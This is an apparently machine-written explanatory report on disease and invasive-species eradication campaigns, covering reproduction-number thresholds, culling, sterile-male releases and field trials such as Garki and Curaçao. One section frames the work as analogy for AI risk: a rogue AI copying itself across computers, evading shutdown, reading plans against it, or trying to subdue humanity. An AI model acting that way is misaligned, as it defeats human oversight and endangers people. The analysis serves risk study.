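# Eradication campaigns against diseases and invasive species, and what they show about eliminating distributed populations

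## What eradication means and which campaigns are compared

Eradication is the deliberate and permanent removal of every member of a population that reproduces and spreads, such as a virus, a parasitic worm, an insect pest or the rats on an island. Organised attempts go back more than a century. In 1909, according to *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research*, the American oil magnate John D. Rockefeller funded a commission to eradicate hookworm. A similar one for yellow fever followed in 1915. Campaigns have since eradicated two diseases, smallpox in people and rinderpest in cattle, and have removed rats from many islands. Other campaigns, some of them very large, collapsed or have run for decades without finishing.

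### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Early campaigners used "elimination" and "eradication" loosely. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the terms in malaria work, traces the first official distinction between the two to a 1982 conference report. The definitions most health agencies now follow come from a March 1997 workshop at Dahlem in Berlin, which Dowdle summarised in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*.

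In the Dahlem scheme, control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and keeping it there through continued effort. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease. Elimination means zero in a defined area, again with continued effort. The workshop distinguished between eliminating a disease, which means that nobody in the area falls ill even if the microbe remains (neonatal tetanus, whose bacterium lives on in the soil), and eliminating an infection, which means that the microbe has stopped spreading there (measles or polio, in the regions that have managed it). Eradication means permanent, worldwide zero, after which vaccination and treatment can stop, as with smallpox. Extinction would mean that the agent no longer exists anywhere, including in laboratories. Dowdle had no example of extinction, and none of the campaigns compared here has achieved it, since two laboratories still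 keep smallpox virus.

A country that has eliminated a disease has to keep watching its borders for as long as the disease persists elsewhere. Eradication is attractive because it lets every country stop. Dowdle acknowledges its drawbacks: higher costs in the short term, a greater chance of failure, staff and money drawn away from other diseases, and the risk that war will interrupt the programme.

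Two other usages cause confusion. Health agencies sometimes announce the "elimination of a disease as a public health problem", which is a political target and need not be zero. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac and colleagues, 2013) gives the target for leprosy as less than one case per 10,000 people. And people who clear rats from an island call the result eradication, although the species thrives elsewhere. A working group at a 1998 conference in Atlanta, whose report the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published, wanted doctors to use the word this way too, replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication". The Dahlem participants had considered that phrase a contradiction. Eradication still means zero worldwide for a disease, but zero within a defined area for an invasive species.

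### One disease, several verdicts

Guinea worm shows how much the choice of word can matter. People usually catch it by drinking pond water containing tiny water fleas that carry the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, often on the leg or foot. When sufferers put the limb in water to ease the burning, the worm releases its larvae and the cycle starts again. There is no vaccine or drug for the disease, so the campaign relies on filters, clean wells, a larvicide for ponds, health education and keeping patients out of the water.

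In 1986 an estimated 3.5 million people a year had Guinea worm disease. In 2025 ten people had it, according to *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) from the Carter Center, which was founded by former US president Jimmy Carter and has led the campaign since 1986. As an effort to control the disease, the campaign has done about as well as any could. It has also achieved elimination nearly everywhere, since the World Health Organization (WHO) has certified 200 countries and territories as free of the worm. It has not yet achieved eradication. Our World in Data's reference page *Eradication of Diseases* (2014, updated 2024) lists target dates of 1991, 2009, 2015, 2020 and now 2030.

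Cameroon reported no human case of Guinea worm in 2024 or 2025, so it did well on the narrower Dahlem test, elimination of the disease. Yet its dogs and cats accounted for 445 of the world's 694 known cases and infections in 2025 (Carter Center, 2026). WHO had certified the country free of Guinea worm in 2007, but declared it endemic again in April 2026. Animal infections count because the same species of worm infects animals and people. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* (Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues) reports that WHO made this explicit in 2023, when it began requiring at least three consecutive years with no adult female worm in any human or animal in the world.

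### Reproduction numbers, generation time and reservoirs

The first two of the four ideas that recur in every campaign are reproduction numbers. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone is susceptible and nobody intervenes. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under actual conditions, with whatever immunity, treatment, trapping or poison is in place. The population grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A campaign has to push R below 1 and hold it there until nothing is left. Population models can turn that requirement into thresholds for how many hosts to vaccinate or how many animals to kill.

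How long the decline takes also depends on the generation time, the interval between one case and the cases it gives rise to. If 1,000 cases remain and R is 0.5, the number halves each generation and reaches about one after ten generations. If R is 0.9, the same decline takes 66 generations. For a disease with a generation time of two weeks, these declines would take less than five months and about two and a half years, respectively. Guinea worm takes 10 to 14 months to complete its cycle, according to WHO, so the same declines would take roughly ten years and more than sixty. Campaign managers would also have to wait about a year to learn whether an intervention against it had worked.

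The fourth idea is the reservoir, a place or host where the target persists out of the campaign's reach. Dowdle names three main signs that a disease is eradicable: an effective way to interrupt transmission exists, practical tests can detect the infections that matter, and the agent depends on humans, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. Guinea worm seemed to meet the last condition until 2012, when the programme found infected dogs in Chad. Since then, most recorded infections have been in animals.

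The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) describes a case in Gambella, Ethiopia, where a worm emerged from a 29-year-old man in January 2026. He gathered wood in the forests and drank there from ponds that baboons also used. Health workers had admitted him to a containment centre before the worm appeared, so it reached no water source. A team then visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people, examined 881 dogs and 282 cats, and found nothing. Because the worm takes so long to develop, investigators had to look for a source that could have infected him between November 2024 and March 2025. One candidate was a baboon with five emerging worms, found in November 2024 about 24 kilometres from his village. Genetic comparison may or may not confirm the link.

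His was the only human case that national programmes worldwide had reported for January to May 2026, though that figure is provisional. Cameroon's animal infections were falling too, from 250 in the first four months of 2025 to 88 in the same months of 2026. These counts include only known infections, and genetic work that researchers presented at a Carter Center meeting in spring 2026 confirmed that every endemic country is missing some.

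It is still unclear whether infected animals will prevent the eradication of Guinea worm or only delay it. Dowdle accepted that a separate reservoir does not rule out eradication if the campaign has tools that work on it, and rinderpest was eradicated even though it infected several animal species. Most dogs have owners, who can tie them up during the transmission season and bury fish waste instead of feeding it to them. Chad cut infections in dogs by 92% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). Wild animals such as baboons cannot be tethered. Hopkins and colleagues think that infected dogs drive most of the remaining foci, in which case infections in wild animals would die out once dogs are free of the worm. But they also think that baboons are sustaining transmission in Ethiopia, and wider searches in South Sudan in 2024 found worms in 14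 small wild carnivores. If wild animals can sustain the worm by themselves, even perfect control in dogs will not eliminate it there. Insecurity compounds the problem in Mali and South Sudan, where health workers cannot reach some of the affected areas. It is also delaying certification in Sudan, which has not detected a case since 2002.

### The campaigns

Early campaigns against yellow fever and yaws failed. The yellow fever campaign targeted mosquitoes in towns and ports, but the virus also circulates between monkeys and mosquitoes in tropical forests, where no team could reach it. Yaws, a disfiguring skin infection that one injection of penicillin can cure, came back because treatment teams missed many people with latent infections, who relapsed and infected others after the organised search for cases had lapsed. WHO has since resumed the effort to eradicate yaws, but its 2026 report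 on neglected tropical diseases describes that effort as off track, according to the summary reproduced in allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action*.

| Target | Main dates | Area | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever (virus, spread by mosquitoes) | 1915 to the 1930s | Americas and West Africa | Failed; forest reservoir |
| Rinderpest (virus of cattle and related animals) | 1920s to 2011 | Africa, Asia and Europe | Eradication |
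| Yaws (bacterium) | 1952 to 1964; new effort since 2012 | 46 countries in the first campaign | Steep fall, then return; unfinished |
| Malaria (parasite, spread by mosquitoes) | 1955 to 1969 | World, except most of sub-Saharan Africa | Global goal abandoned; elimination in many countries |
| Smallpox (virus) | Intensified programme 1967 to 1980 | World | Eradication; last natural case in 1977 |
| Guinea worm (parasitic worm) | Since 1986 | 20 countries in Africa and Asia at the start | Unfinished; 10 human cases in 2025 |
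| Polio (virus) | Since 1988 | World | Unfinished; two of three wild types gone |
| Rats and mice on islands | Since the 1960s | Single islands worldwide | Success in most attempts |
| Screwworm (fly whose larvae eat living flesh) | 1950s to 2006 | United States south to Panama | Success across the region, then reinvasion |
| Red imported fire ant | 1957 to the 1970s; since 2001 | Southern United States; Queensland, Australia | Failed in the United States; unfinished in Australia |

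The smallpox row covers one campaign that had to succeed in every country, whereas the island rodents row covers hundreds of separate attempts, each on a single island. A success rate calculated from the last column would therefore mean very little. Some of the outcomes are also not final, because an elimination lasts only if people keep working to maintain it. CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, a news brief from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in June 2026 that a second screwworm case had been found in Texas, five miles from the first, and that the United States might lose its measles elimination status.

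### Why people who study AI risk look at these campaigns

Eradication campaigns are relevant to two worries about artificial intelligence. The first is that a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers or users, might run as many copies on many computers. Humans would then have to find and shut down every copy, and also find and delete any stored model files that a person or another copy could use to start new ones. The second worry is that a hostile AI might try to subdue or eliminate humanity. It might run into the same difficulties that campaigners have met with worms and fire ants, because humanity is also a dispersed population, of some eight billion, that reproduces, hides and fights back. Both comparisons are loose. For example, a rogue AI might be able to read the plans for eliminating it and copy itself to another continent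 within hours, which neither the smallpox virus nor a rat could do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical population models show what conditions are needed for numbers to reach zero, given assumptions about how the target spreads. They are most useful for ruling out strategies. If a plan leaves the reproduction number, R, above 1 even under generous assumptions, continuing it for longer will not help. The models do not cover practical obstacles, such as whether vaccinators can get past a roadblock.

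Field experiments come closer to proving cause and effect. Ecologists remove animals from some plots, leave others alone, and watch what moves back in. But the plots are small and the studies short, so applying results from a few hectares to a continent is guesswork. Campaign histories cover eradication at full scale, including the effects of money, politics and war. However, there are only a handful of them, they differ from one another in many ways at once, and any explanation of why smallpox eradication worked is made with hindsight.

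Statistical comparisons of large numbers of attempts partly make up for this, because they can show which features tend to go with success. But managers usually try the easier islands first, and failed attempts are less likely to reach a journal or a database, so selection bias probably makes the raw success rates too high. Declaring success requires separate statistics to estimate how long and how hard a team must search without finding anything before it can reasonably conclude that nothing is there.

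Efforts to clear computer worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) are closer to the AI case in one respect, because the target is software that copies itself from machine to machine. But that software followed fixed instructions or its operators' commands and did no planning of its own. Any of this evidence has to be applied to AI one feature at a time, because a case may resemble AI in one way, such as the need to find every copy, but not in another, such as how fast the copies multiply.

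## What population models say a campaign must achieve

Health workers can eliminate a disease without vaccinating everyone. Suppose one case would infect R0 other people if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, the same share of those infections never happens, and the case infects only R0 × (1 − p) people. The number of cases falls when that product is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R0. This threshold is 80% for an R0 of 5 and 99% for an R0 of 100.

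These are shares of people who must be immune, and vaccines sometimes fail, so a campaign has to vaccinate a larger share. A vaccine that works in 95% of recipients has to reach about 84% of the population to stop a disease with an R0 of 5. It cannot stop a disease with an R0 of 100, because R would still be 5 even if health workers vaccinated everyone.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a region of ten equally large districts whose residents seldom travel, vaccinators might immunise 90% of people in nine districts and 20% in the tenth against a disease with an R0 of 5. Average immunity would be 83%, above the 80% threshold. R would be 0.5 in the nine districts, where outbreaks would soon die out, but 4 in the tenth, where the disease would spread and travellers would keep carrying it back to the others. R for the whole region can never be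 lower than R in the district where it is highest. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same problem exists between countries, because uncontrolled spread in one place can restart outbreaks in places that had stopped them.

### Isolation, tracing and spread before symptoms

Without a vaccine, health workers can still isolate people who fall ill, then trace and quarantine their contacts. According to *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004), whether this is enough depends on R0 and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

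If every patient is isolated at the first symptom, each case infects only R0 × θ others, where θ is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms. The outbreak then ends if θ is below 1/R0. If isolation works for only a share ε of patients, R becomes R0 × (1 − ε + εθ). With an R0 of 5 and a θ of 10%, perfect isolation brings R down to 0.5, and isolating 90% of patients brings it to 0.95. Isolating 75% leaves R at about 1.6, so the outbreak grows.

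Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses. The fourth column below is the product of the two upper estimates, which gives the worst case under perfect isolation.

| Virus | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation, worst case | Conclusion of Fraser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | About 1 to 7 | Below 11% | 0.8 | Isolation alone can control it |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 2 | Isolation plus contact tracing can control it |
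| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | 10.5 | Very difficult to control |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 5 | Isolation and tracing would have achieved little early on |

The influenza R0 of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school and is an upper bound. But even if R0 were 3 and 40% of transmission happened before symptoms (θ), perfect isolation of people with symptoms would leave R at 1.2, and the outbreak would still grow. HIV spreads more slowly than smallpox but is much harder to stop by these means, because people can pass it on for years before they fall ill. Smallpox is fairly contagious, but it causes a visible rash, and most transmission happens after the rash appears.

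Contact tracing helps most when θ is in the middle of the range. Fraser and colleagues found that it could then cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation was more than 90% effective. If θ is very low, isolation alone achieves nearly all the reduction in transmission. If θ is very high, most infected people have already infected others by the time anyone looks for them, so neither measure makes much difference.

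All of this assumes the best case, in which patients enter isolation instantly and tracers miss nobody. A patient who waits two days before going to hospital infects people in the meantime, which has the same effect as a higher θ. Delays do more harm when the generation time is short, because the outbreak grows faster. A growing outbreak doubles roughly every 0.69 × T/(R0 − 1) days, where T is the generation time in days. With an R0 of 3 and a generation time of ten days, cases double every three and a half days. With a generation time of three days, as in the influenza estimates, they double about once a day, so a two-day delay leaves about four times as many cases to trace.

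Health authorities contained SARS after about 800 deaths, but the related virus that causes COVID-19 is still circulating. Thompson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to θ, since people without symptoms caused a substantial share of COVID-19 infections. They add that mass testing can partly replace symptoms as a way of finding cases. They also note that tracing teams can interview only so many people a day, a limit the 2004 model leaves out. A team that could have contained an outbreak at twenty cases may be unable to contain it at two thousand, even though R0 and θ have not changed.

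*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulates such an escape and illustrates how much early detection matters. The chance of an epidemic was below 10% when R0 was under 1.5, and most of the remaining risk came from outbreaks that nobody noticed. When health authorities detected the escape in time, they contained it in nearly every run, typically after three infections. But the simulations also assumed that authorities would close 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks.

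### Removing animals faster than they breed

Culling follows the same arithmetic as vaccination. If a population multiplies by a factor g between one cull and the next, hunters have to remove more than 1 − 1/g of it each time to shrink it. According to field estimates collected in Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, feral pigs under culling can increase by 86% a year, goats by 75%, donkeys by 23% and horses by 20%. At those rates, hunters would have to kill about 46% of the pigs and 17% of the horses every year to stop their numbers rising.

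Bomford and O'Brien worked for an Australian government research bureau, and the criteria for eradication that they published in 1995 are still in wide use. The first three are essential:

1. The campaign removes animals faster than they can replace themselves, at every population density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk from the methods in use.

The other three determine whether eradication is a better choice than permanent control:

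4. Searchers can detect the animals when very few are left.
5. The benefits outweigh the costs by more than they would under control, after discounting future benefits.
6. The social and political environment is suitable.

By these standards, neither goats nor rabbits could be eradicated from mainland Australia. Goats fail the second criterion because farm animals keep escaping and some hunters release goats to hunt. The fifth criterion is hard to meet because eradication costs a lot now and its benefits arrive over decades. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of benefit in thirty years' time is worth about six cents today. San Clemente Island, off California, is an example of the sixth criterion going unmet. The US Navy tried to shoot the island's feral goats from helicopters, but a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which did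 not work.

The first criterion is strict because it must hold "at every population density". A method that kills half the pigs in a crowded valley will fail if it kills only a third of them once they are scarce. Animals also tend to breed faster after a cull. Hunters took twelve years to clear goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand territory of 2,943 hectares, and the vegetation grew back as they worked. The surviving goats had more to eat and doubled their birth rate, so hunters had to remove twice the proportion each year to keep numbers falling.

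This rule applies most clearly to campaigns that hunt or trap repeatedly, as the New Zealand institute Landcare Research notes in its own list of seven eradication rules. When a helicopter crew baits a whole island in a few days, the rats have almost no time to breed. The third criterion then matters most, because every rat has to find and eat a lethal dose.

The second criterion, that immigration must be zero, is more controversial. In *Potential effects of incorporating fertility control into typical culling regimes*, a model of wild pigs, immigration overwhelmed the effects of culling whether the pigs bred quickly or slowly. *Modeling ecological traps for the control of feral pigs* disputes the criterion. If animals move into cleared land because it is empty, hunters who keep killing them there will gradually deplete the surrounding population too. That works only if the kill rate stays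 high and the species breeds slowly, and feral pigs seem a poor candidate given the growth rates above. It would also take years of continuous killing, during which the campaign would be indistinguishable from one meant only to control the population.

Rangers at Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares after spending an initial 18,000 Australian dollars on baiting. Baiting the surrounding land to keep new foxes out then cost about 16,000 dollars a year. How fast a species spreads may matter even more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, large rodents that breed quickly but do not travel far. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly but disperse much further.

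### Why the last animals cost the most

Suppose a hunter has a 1% chance of finding any given goat on any given day. With 1,000 goats on the island, he shoots about ten a day. With ten left, he shoots about one every ten days, and the last goat takes him 100 days on average. The first 500 take only about 69 days. The hunting time per goat rises in inverse proportion to the number remaining, even if the hunter's skill and the goats' wariness stay the same.

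In this simple case, the hunter still removes the same proportion of the goats each week, so a campaign that keeps paying him will eventually succeed if the goats do not breed too fast. The campaign is at risk when managers cut the budget because he returns without a kill, or when the remaining goats are harder to find than the first ones. On Raoul Island, according to Bomford and O'Brien, killing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each. The survivors of each year's cull had learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the regrown vegetation gave them more cover.

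Campaigns can sometimes overcome this problem by changing methods. When possums on Kapiti Island in New Zealand became too scarce to trap, teams brought in trained dogs. Goat hunters release radio-collared "Judas goats", which seek out the remaining wild goats and lead the hunters to them. This method works because goats are sociable, and it does not work on feral pigs, which are less so.

### Ten survivors

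If an operation kills 99.9% of the 10,000 rats on an island, ten survive. To return to 10,000, they must multiply by 1,000, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the population doubles every three months, it recovers in about two and a half years. After a 99% kill, the 100 survivors would take about 20 months. Each further tenfold reduction in survivors delays recovery by only about 3.3 doublings, or ten months.

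Something very close to this happened on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on the island, at a cost of about £1.5 million. Its staff stayed for three months and saw no rats, but a visitor saw one in March 2012. Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, compared the DNA of rats from before and after the operation and estimated from the change in genetic diversity that 60 to 80 animals had survived. The method is imprecise, and the true number could have been half or double that. By 2016 the population was back at 50,000 to 100,000, about the same as before the poisoning. The operation had therefore killed roughly 99.9% of the rats, and the surviving population had doubled about ten times in under five years.

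Michael Brooke, one of the researchers, told National Geographic (2016) that a female rat has about six pups every few months and that her daughters can breed at two to three months old. He said an eradication project either succeeds or fails. Killing 99.9% of the rats would control the population well for a year or two, but it would be nearly worthless for eradication unless the team found the survivors while there were still only a few dozen.

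### When small populations die out by themselves

A population reduced to a few survivors may die out by chance. The last rats might all be male, or the last infected person might stay at home and infect no one. Mathematicians can calculate the probability of extinction if they assume that individuals reproduce and die independently of one another at constant rates.

An individual will next either die or give birth, and birth is R times as likely as death, where R is the average number of offspring. A death ends the individual's line, while a birth leaves two individuals whose lines must both die out for the original line to end. If q is the chance that one individual's line eventually dies out, the chance that both lines do is q², so q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R). When R is above 1, the solution is q = 1/R, and the chance that a population of n individuals goes extinct is (1/R)^n, because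 all n lines must die out. When R is 1 or less, extinction is eventually certain.

With an R of 2, a single survivor's line has a 50% chance of dying out, but for ten survivors, the chance that every line dies out is about 1 in 1,000. With an R of 1.1, that chance rises to 39%. The remaining population therefore has a substantial chance of dying out by luck only when very few individuals are left or the campaign has already brought R close to 1. On Henderson, even if each rat had produced only 1.1 successors on average, the chance of all 70 survivors' lines dying out would have been about 1 in 800.

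The formula is less accurate when its assumptions don't hold. If a few individuals cause most of the new cases and many cause none, as with SARS, small outbreaks die out more often than it predicts. If every individual has about the same number of offspring, outbreaks die out less often than it predicts. The formula also ignores sex, so it does not apply to a lone male rat. Thompson and colleagues caution against confusing an outbreak that fades out by chance with one that health workers have brought under control. After a chance fade-out, R is still above 1, so the next imported case may well start an epidemic.

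Allee effects, named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, make some populations easier to eradicate. An Allee effect occurs when low density reduces survival or reproduction, for example because males and females can no longer find each other. If the effect is strong enough, R falls below 1 once the population drops below a critical density, and the campaign can stop before it has killed the last individual. The opposite happened on Raoul Island, where the remaining goats had more food and produced more kids. Both effects can occur in the same species, with extra breeding at moderate densities and a shortage of mates at very low ones.

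Campaign managers can rarely count on this. Viruses do not need mates, and Bomford and O'Brien point out that nobody knows the minimum viable population for most pests and that a single fertile pair is sometimes enough.

### Sterile males

In *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication* (1955), the American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed creating a shortage of fertile mates by releasing large numbers of sterile males into a wild insect population. Females that mate with them lay eggs that do not hatch. If sterile males outnumber wild ones by nine to one and females choose at random, only one mating in ten produces offspring.

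The second and third columns below follow a worked example from *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes*. The example starts with a million wild males in a population that would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and a factory supplies nine million sterile males per generation. The last column applies the same growth rate to an ordinary campaign that kills 90% of the insects in every generation.

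| Generation | Wild males, with sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Wild males, with a 90% kill instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 131,580 | 68 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 9,535 | 944 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | 62,500 |
| 6 | 0 | | 31,250 |

Killing 90% of the insects and releasing nine million sterile males both halve the population in the first generation. Repeating the 90% kill would keep halving it, taking about twenty generations to reach the last insect. Repeating the sterile release takes only five, because the number of sterile males stays the same as the wild population shrinks. The releases act like an Allee effect that gets stronger as the insects become rarer.

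Trapping and poisoning have the opposite problem of becoming less efficient as the population shrinks. A trap catches fewer animals when they are scarce, and baiting a square kilometre costs the same whether it contains a thousand rats or one. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* describes this loss of efficacy at low density as a particular weakness of pesticides, trapping and hunting. Sterile males look for the remaining females themselves, so the campaign doesn't have to pay people to find them.

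Sterile males are much less useful against a large population. With fivefold growth, R is 5 divided by one more than the number of sterile males per wild male, so the ratio has to be above four to one for the population to shrink. Nine million sterile males would therefore fail against any population with more than 2.25 million wild males. It makes sense to reduce the population with insecticide first, because insecticide kills the most insects per dollar when there are many of them, and to release sterile males afterwards.

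The example also assumes that sterile males compete for females as well as wild ones do. If they are only a third as successful, a ratio of nine to one has the effect of three to one, R is 1.25, and the population grows despite the releases. Field trials are needed to find out how well factory-reared insects compete. The releases also have to cover the whole population, because a mated female who flies in from outside lays fertile eggs whatever the local ratio is. In *Relative Efficiency of Various Genetic Mechanisms for Suppression of Insect Populations*, Knipling and Klassen (1976) later compared several alternatives to plain sterility, most of them also at nine to one, but this comparison was theoretical too.

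### Targets that change

Most of these models treat R0, catch rates and mating success as fixed, but in a real campaign they change. People tire of quarantine, or take it more seriously when they see neighbours die. A budget cut lowers the catch rate, and a wet year raises the birth rate. Managers can allow for such changes by aiming well below the threshold instead of just under it.

Adaptation by the target is harder to allow for, because the campaign causes it. Animals can learn within a lifetime, as the Raoul Island goats did. They can also inherit traits that kept their parents alive, such as wariness of traps or resistance to a poison, and then the third criterion of Bomford and O'Brien no longer holds. Pathogens evolve too. Thompson and colleagues cite two variants of the COVID-19 virus: Alpha, which spread more easily than its predecessors, and Omicron, which evaded much of the immunity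 people had from vaccines and earlier infections. Measures that could control a pathogen when it first appeared may no longer control it a year later.

A campaign that is quick and nearly complete gives its target less opportunity to adapt than one that repeats the same method for years. Two years after the failed 2011 operation on Henderson Island, Amos and colleagues fed rats there the same poison, and all 26 that received at least 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died. The 2011 survivors had apparently been lucky or had not come across enough bait, and their descendants were no harder to poison.

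Suppose that a campaign against a million insects holds R at 0.5 for all but 100 of them, which have an inherited resistance that gives them an R of 1.5. The total falls for nine generations, to fewer than 6,000. A manager who saw this decline of more than 99% might well ask for money to finish the job, but by then about two-thirds of the remaining insects are resistant. The total begins to rise in the tenth generation, and by the twenty-third it is back above a million, with almost every insect resistant. The campaign needed to bring R below 1 for the 100 resistant insects too, and the average R for the million did not show that it had failed to do so.

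## Field experiments on removal, reinvasion and resistance

A population that vanishes during a campaign may have vanished for another reason. A cold winter can kill flies, and a dry year can reduce malaria. Researchers running a field trial can check for other causes by leaving some places untreated for comparison. They can also measure directly whether the treatment has its intended effect, such as making eggs infertile.

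### Sanibel and Curaçao

*Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males* (Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling, 1955) describes cage tests of screwworm flies, which lay their eggs on wounds. Females mated only once, and sterilised males competed for them about as well as normal males did. Knipling's plan to swamp wild males with sterile ones required the sterile males to compete as well outdoors.

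The researchers tried to check this on the Texas coast but found no eggs to examine, apparently because strong winds blew the released flies away. They then moved to Sanibel, a small island off the west coast of Florida. Baumhover (2002), in *A Personal Account of Developing the Sterile Insect Technique*, recalls that his team expected few wild flies there because the island had no livestock. But the flies were as common as on the mainland, living on feral cats, opossums and rabbits. The team kept wounded goats in pens and collected the eggs that flies laid on them. If a batch of eggs failed to hatch, the mother had probably mated with a sterile male. In the winter of 1952–53 the team released 100 sterile males per square mile, and within eight weeks every batch was sterile. In the twelfth week they found a fertile one. Sanibel is two miles from the mainland according to Baumhover, or four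 according to the US National Agricultural Library's *Sanibel, Florida*. Screwworms can easily fly either distance, so the team gave up on eradication there.

Curaçao, a Dutch island of 170 square miles, is 40 miles from Venezuela, which the researchers thought was too far for screwworm flies to travel. In the two weeks before releases began, they collected 288 batches of eggs, all of them fertile. From March 1954 they released 200 sterile flies per square mile, but only 15% of batches were sterile and the number of batches kept rising. They then released 800 per square mile on one half of the island and 200 on the other. In the third week, 53% of batches were sterile in the half receiving 800 and 28% in the other. If females chose mates at random, releasing four times as many sterile males should have raised the figure from 28% to 61%. Flies crossing between the halves could explain the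 shortfall.

From 9 August the team released about 800 flies per square mile every week over the whole island. By the seventh week all the eggs were sterile, and after the fourteenth the team found none. Wild screwworms were already in seasonal decline, which would explain some of the fall in numbers but not why the eggs failed to hatch.

The two islands differed in more than isolation. For example, Curaçao received several times as many flies per square mile. But Sanibel's lower rate was enough to make every batch of eggs sterile for a time, so a shortage of flies probably doesn't explain the failure there. The fertile batch might have come from a female that survived on the island rather than from an immigrant, and it is impossible to tell which from the egg counts.

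A 1957 test on the Florida mainland strengthens the case for isolation. Baumhover and his colleagues released 1,000 sterile flies per square mile each week over 2,000 square miles, a higher rate than on Curaçao. In sixteen weeks, the weekly count of egg batches fell from 575 to 17, and sterility reached about 70%. But eggs remained numerous in the north, and wild flies could keep arriving from outside.

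Immigration matters less as the treated area grows. If flies typically flew up to ten miles into the treated area, they could reach about 70% of a square area of 2,000 square miles, but only about 17% of one of 50,000 square miles.

Screwworms were back on Curaçao by 1971 according to Baumhover, or 1975 according to Skoda (2025). Baumhover thinks they arrived on livestock shipped in for slaughter. A second campaign removed them in 1977.

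### The Garki project

By the 1960s, several projects had failed to stop malaria in the West African savanna by spraying houses with insecticide. Their managers could suggest many reasons, including missed houses, resistant mosquitoes and infected visitors, but had not collected the data to tell which were responsible. WHO and the Nigerian government ran a trial from 1969 to 1976 in Garki, a district of northern Nigeria, to find out. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) reports the results.

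The researchers first measured malaria for 18 months without intervening. Every child aged one to eight whom they followed tested positive at least once. They then gave three areas different treatments for 18 months and left other villages untreated. To make the groups comparable, they ranked clusters of villages by mosquito numbers and assigned each treatment one cluster from the upper half and one from the lower.

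| Treatment | Villages | People | Share of people infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying houses with propoxur, an insecticide | 104 | 32,828 | About a quarter lower than expected without spraying |
| Spraying, plus drugs for everyone every 10 weeks | 54 | 14,129 | 2 to 28%, depending on season |
| Spraying, plus drugs every 2 weeks in the wet season and every 10 weeks in the dry season | 6 | 1,810 | 1 to 5%, depending on season |

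The most intensive treatment was very successful as a control measure, but it never stopped transmission for long. The researchers knew this because they withheld the drugs from infants until their first infection, and infants kept becoming infected.

Before spraying, the mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria was about a thousand times the minimum the parasite needs to persist (an R0 of about 1,000). Spraying cut that capacity by about 90%, leaving it at about a hundred times the minimum.

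Molineaux and Gramiccia ruled out most of the usual explanations for malaria's persistence. The insecticide killed nearly all the mosquitoes exposed to it. Villages close to unsprayed land did no worse than those further away, so incoming mosquitoes were not the cause. People who travelled had somewhat more malaria, but not enough to explain why it persisted. The main remaining cause was that some mosquitoes rested outdoors after feeding and never touched a sprayed wall. If 10% of mosquitoes do this, even a perfect insecticide cannot cut transmission by more than about 90%. Chromosome studies suggested that the habit was partly inherited.

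The drugs had a similar gap. Each round reached about 85% of people, but the same people tended to be missed. If the misses were random, only about one person in 300 would miss three rounds in a row, but if the same 15% stay away every time, the parasite always has untreated hosts. Bomford and O'Brien's third criterion, that every individual must be at risk, was not met for either the mosquitoes or the people.

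In the first wet season after treatment ended, infection in the villages that had received the most drugs temporarily rose above the level in untreated villages. People had lost some of their immunity, but fevers did not become more common.

The Garki researchers also built a new model of malaria that included the immunity people acquire from repeated infection. In the standard model, built by the British malariologist George Macdonald, malaria dies out when R0 is below 1 and soon infects nearly everyone when R0 is above it. The new model had almost exactly the same threshold, but above it the share of people testing positive rose more slowly and levelled off at about 60%. The researchers fitted the model to one year of data from two villages, and it then agreed fairly well with three years of data from four villages in Garki and with data from a separate spraying trial in Kisumu, Kenya.

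Because the curve is flat at high levels of transmission, a campaign has to cut transmission a great deal before infection becomes noticeably rarer. Getting from moderate infection to none then takes a smaller reduction. The model cannot predict how much a given insecticide will reduce transmission in a new place, and Molineaux and Gramiccia say that finding out requires a local trial. Spraying worked much better in Kisumu, probably because more of the mosquitoes there rested indoors.

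### One rat

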